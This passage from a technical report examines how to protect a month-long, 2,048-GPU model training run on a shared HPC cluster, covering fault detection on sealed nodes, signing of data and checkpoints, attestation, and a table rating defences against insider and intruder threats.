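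### Running nodes that nobody can log in to

GWDG's secure nodes allow no logins and do not run the usual monitoring. On Lablup's cluster, four programs on each node collected 751 kinds of measurements every 30 seconds. The most useful evidence was an error code that the GPU driver writes to the node's log. These codes immediately identified the faulty node and the time of failure in 10 of 21 cases. The other 11 were hard to locate even with all the measurements. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times staff excluded a node from jobs, so finding a bad node early is very useful.

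Some failures produce no error. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a 16-GPU job that hung for about three hours before a timer stopped it. A three-hour hang on Alice's machine would waste 6,144 GPU-hours (3 hours × 2,048 GPUs). Meta looks for the cause of a hang by collecting tracing data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

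A centre can get some of this information without accessing a node's memory. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes fault detection on a cluster using data from Slurm, power distribution units and the management controllers inside the servers. If one node's power use falls while its neighbours stay busy, that node has probably stopped. Staff should have read-only access to those sensors, but not full control of the management controllers.

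The job can also send its own status reports. Suppose it sends 100 bytes per GPU every 30 seconds, containing only a node number, error codes, temperatures and the time of the last step. For 2,048 GPUs, that is about 55 kbit/s, well below a 1 Mbit/s limit on outgoing data. If a malicious program filled every report with weights instead, copying the 140 GB of working weights would take 237 days (both figures are calculated). But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one report, and an attacker who already had the encrypted checkpoints could use it to decrypt them. Alice should therefore fix the format of the reports and reject implausible values, such as a temperature of 4,000 degrees.

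GPUs that calculate wrong results without reporting an error are harder to find. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a check that suits a protected job well. The program repeats a calculation and compares checksums. If they differ, all the GPUs in the server do the same work, and the one that disagrees with the others is faulty. Only the faulty GPU's number has to leave the node. The check is ordinary computation, so it should also work inside an encrypted virtual machine, where NVIDIA disables detailed performance tracing.

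Once a suspect node has left the job, staff can clear its memory, restart it from an ordinary image and test it with made-up data. Meta runs a short training program with settings that should give identical results on every run, then looks for servers whose results differ. Checks before launch also help. On Alps, Slurm did not assign jobs to any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory free. The B300 team checks six conditions in 2.7 seconds before each expensive run.

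A few faults can be traced only by someone who can see the model. Meta once found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had jumped to values above ten million, and engineers traced them to a faulty server. Alice's team would have to do this work itself or show its weights to the centre's staff. Alice would also have to consider sabotage, because an attacker who alters an encrypted LUKS volume scrambles weights in runs of eight, which would look much the same.

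With attested nodes, Alice must also approve changes to the nodes' software during the run. During the Apertus run, the centre's engineers patched NVIDIA's driver to stop nodes from crashing, turned off a memory feature when the nodes started, and replaced faulty network software. The key server would reject nodes changed in these ways until Alice approved their new measurement. Reviewing an urgent patch may leave 2,048 GPUs idle while she reads, but if she approves every urgent patch unread, a malicious administrator can hide a backdoor in one.

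### Signing the data, the code and the checkpoints

Model Signing, a specification and tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets an owner sign a whole directory. It hashes each file and signs a manifest of the hashes. If someone later changes or removes a file, verification fails. The owner can sign with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login identity and records it in a public log. The same method works for datasets and code.

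Alice can sign her dataset and code at home before she uploads them, but checking them on the cluster may be slow. Apertus's prepared text filled 63 TB, and just reading that much through GoCryptFS on Göttingen's 80 nodes would take about five hours (calculated), far too long to repeat after every crash. She could instead use dm-verity, which checks each block as the job reads it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, reports that this smaller project checked whole data files at intervals and that their hashes matched those from launch every time.

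Alice's signature on the container may cover less of the running program than she expects. On Alps, the container engine adds the host's libraries to each container as it starts, including those for the GPUs and the network. A signed container will pass the check even if root has replaced the network library, which handles the gradients. She would have to include these libraries in an attested image or check them separately.

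Checkpoints are harder to sign because the job creates them on the cluster while Alice is asleep. If the signing key is on an ordinary node, an attacker with root access can copy it and sign a doctored checkpoint. In a protected virtual machine, the job can create its own key pair and include the public key in its attestation report.

None of this shows that the signed data are harmless. If someone planted bad examples in a web archive before Alice downloaded it, she will sign them with the rest. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make the same point about software that proves where data came from. It can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

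A signed checkpoint also does not show that the calculation was right. Allen and colleagues call this separate property computational integrity, meaning that the output is what the stated program produces from the stated input. The signature identifies who signed the checkpoint, but the key holder could have signed any file. Attestation gives better evidence because it shows which program started and that the host could not easily interfere.

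Even an attested program can produce wrong weights on a faulty GPU. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed silent hardware errors for six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated one such error every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, 5.5% of interruptions were numerical failures of this kind. Applying that share to Alice's month-long run would give one or two such failures.

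Alice could check a sample of the work by repeating it. The job would save two checkpoints one training step apart, and she would rerun that step on GPUs she trusts. With the batches of 16.8 million tokens that the Apertus team used in its scaling tests, a step that takes 2,048 GPUs 11 seconds would take eight GPUs about 48 minutes, scaling by GPU count, if they had enough memory. For the results to match exactly, the whole run would need repeatable settings like those in Meta's server tests, which turn off some optimisations. On an unprotected node, root could also predict which step would be checked and not tamper with it.

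### What each defence stops

Encryption, attestation and signatures can't keep an administrator from cancelling the job or deleting its files. The best protection against deletion is a copy that the cluster's administrators can't reach. The Agaram team copied its newest checkpoint to another machine about every two hours, and each 33 GB transfer took 30 to 70 minutes. At that speed, Alice's 980 GB would take 15 to 35 hours, so she could lose a day or two of training but not the month. Her copies can stay encrypted, so whoever stores them doesn't need the key. A full checkpoint takes 91 days to send at 1 Mbit/s, so the copies would need an exception to any strict limit on outgoing data, and a thief would look for that exception.

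The table rates each defence against theft, tampering and disruption, in that order. "Good" means that the attacker would need a further flaw or an accomplice, "some" that the defence blocks only certain routes or slows the attacker down, and "none" that it helps little or not at all. The ratings are judgements based on the published designs and attacks, not test results. Those for confidential computing assume that Alice runs the key server, accepts only the cluster's own chips, encrypts traffic between nodes and records her latest checkpoint elsewhere. How much confidential computing would slow a multi-node run is unknown, because the measured slowdowns of 11% to 24% come from a single eight-GPU server. The table omits HPCS because its public version gave any machine a token to join.

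| Defence | User who has gained root | Intruder with an administrator's credentials | Administrator acting in bad faith | Person with hands on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User separation, as at MIT Lincoln Laboratory | some / some / some | none / none / none | none / none / none | none / none / none |
| Virtual cluster, as at SURF | some / some / none | none / none / none | none / none / none | none / none / none |
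| Secure HPC, as at Göttingen | good / some / none | some / some / none | none / none / none, if they run the images or keys | some / none / none |
| Confidential computing on processors and GPUs | good / good / none | good / good / none | good / good / none, if they can't open the servers | some / some / none |
| Signed data, code and checkpoints, without protected memory | none / some / none | none / some / none | none / some / none | none / some / none |
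| Two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data | some / some / none | some / some / none | some / some / none | none / none / none |
| Encrypted copies of checkpoints at another site | none / some / some | none / some / some | none / some / some | none / some / some |
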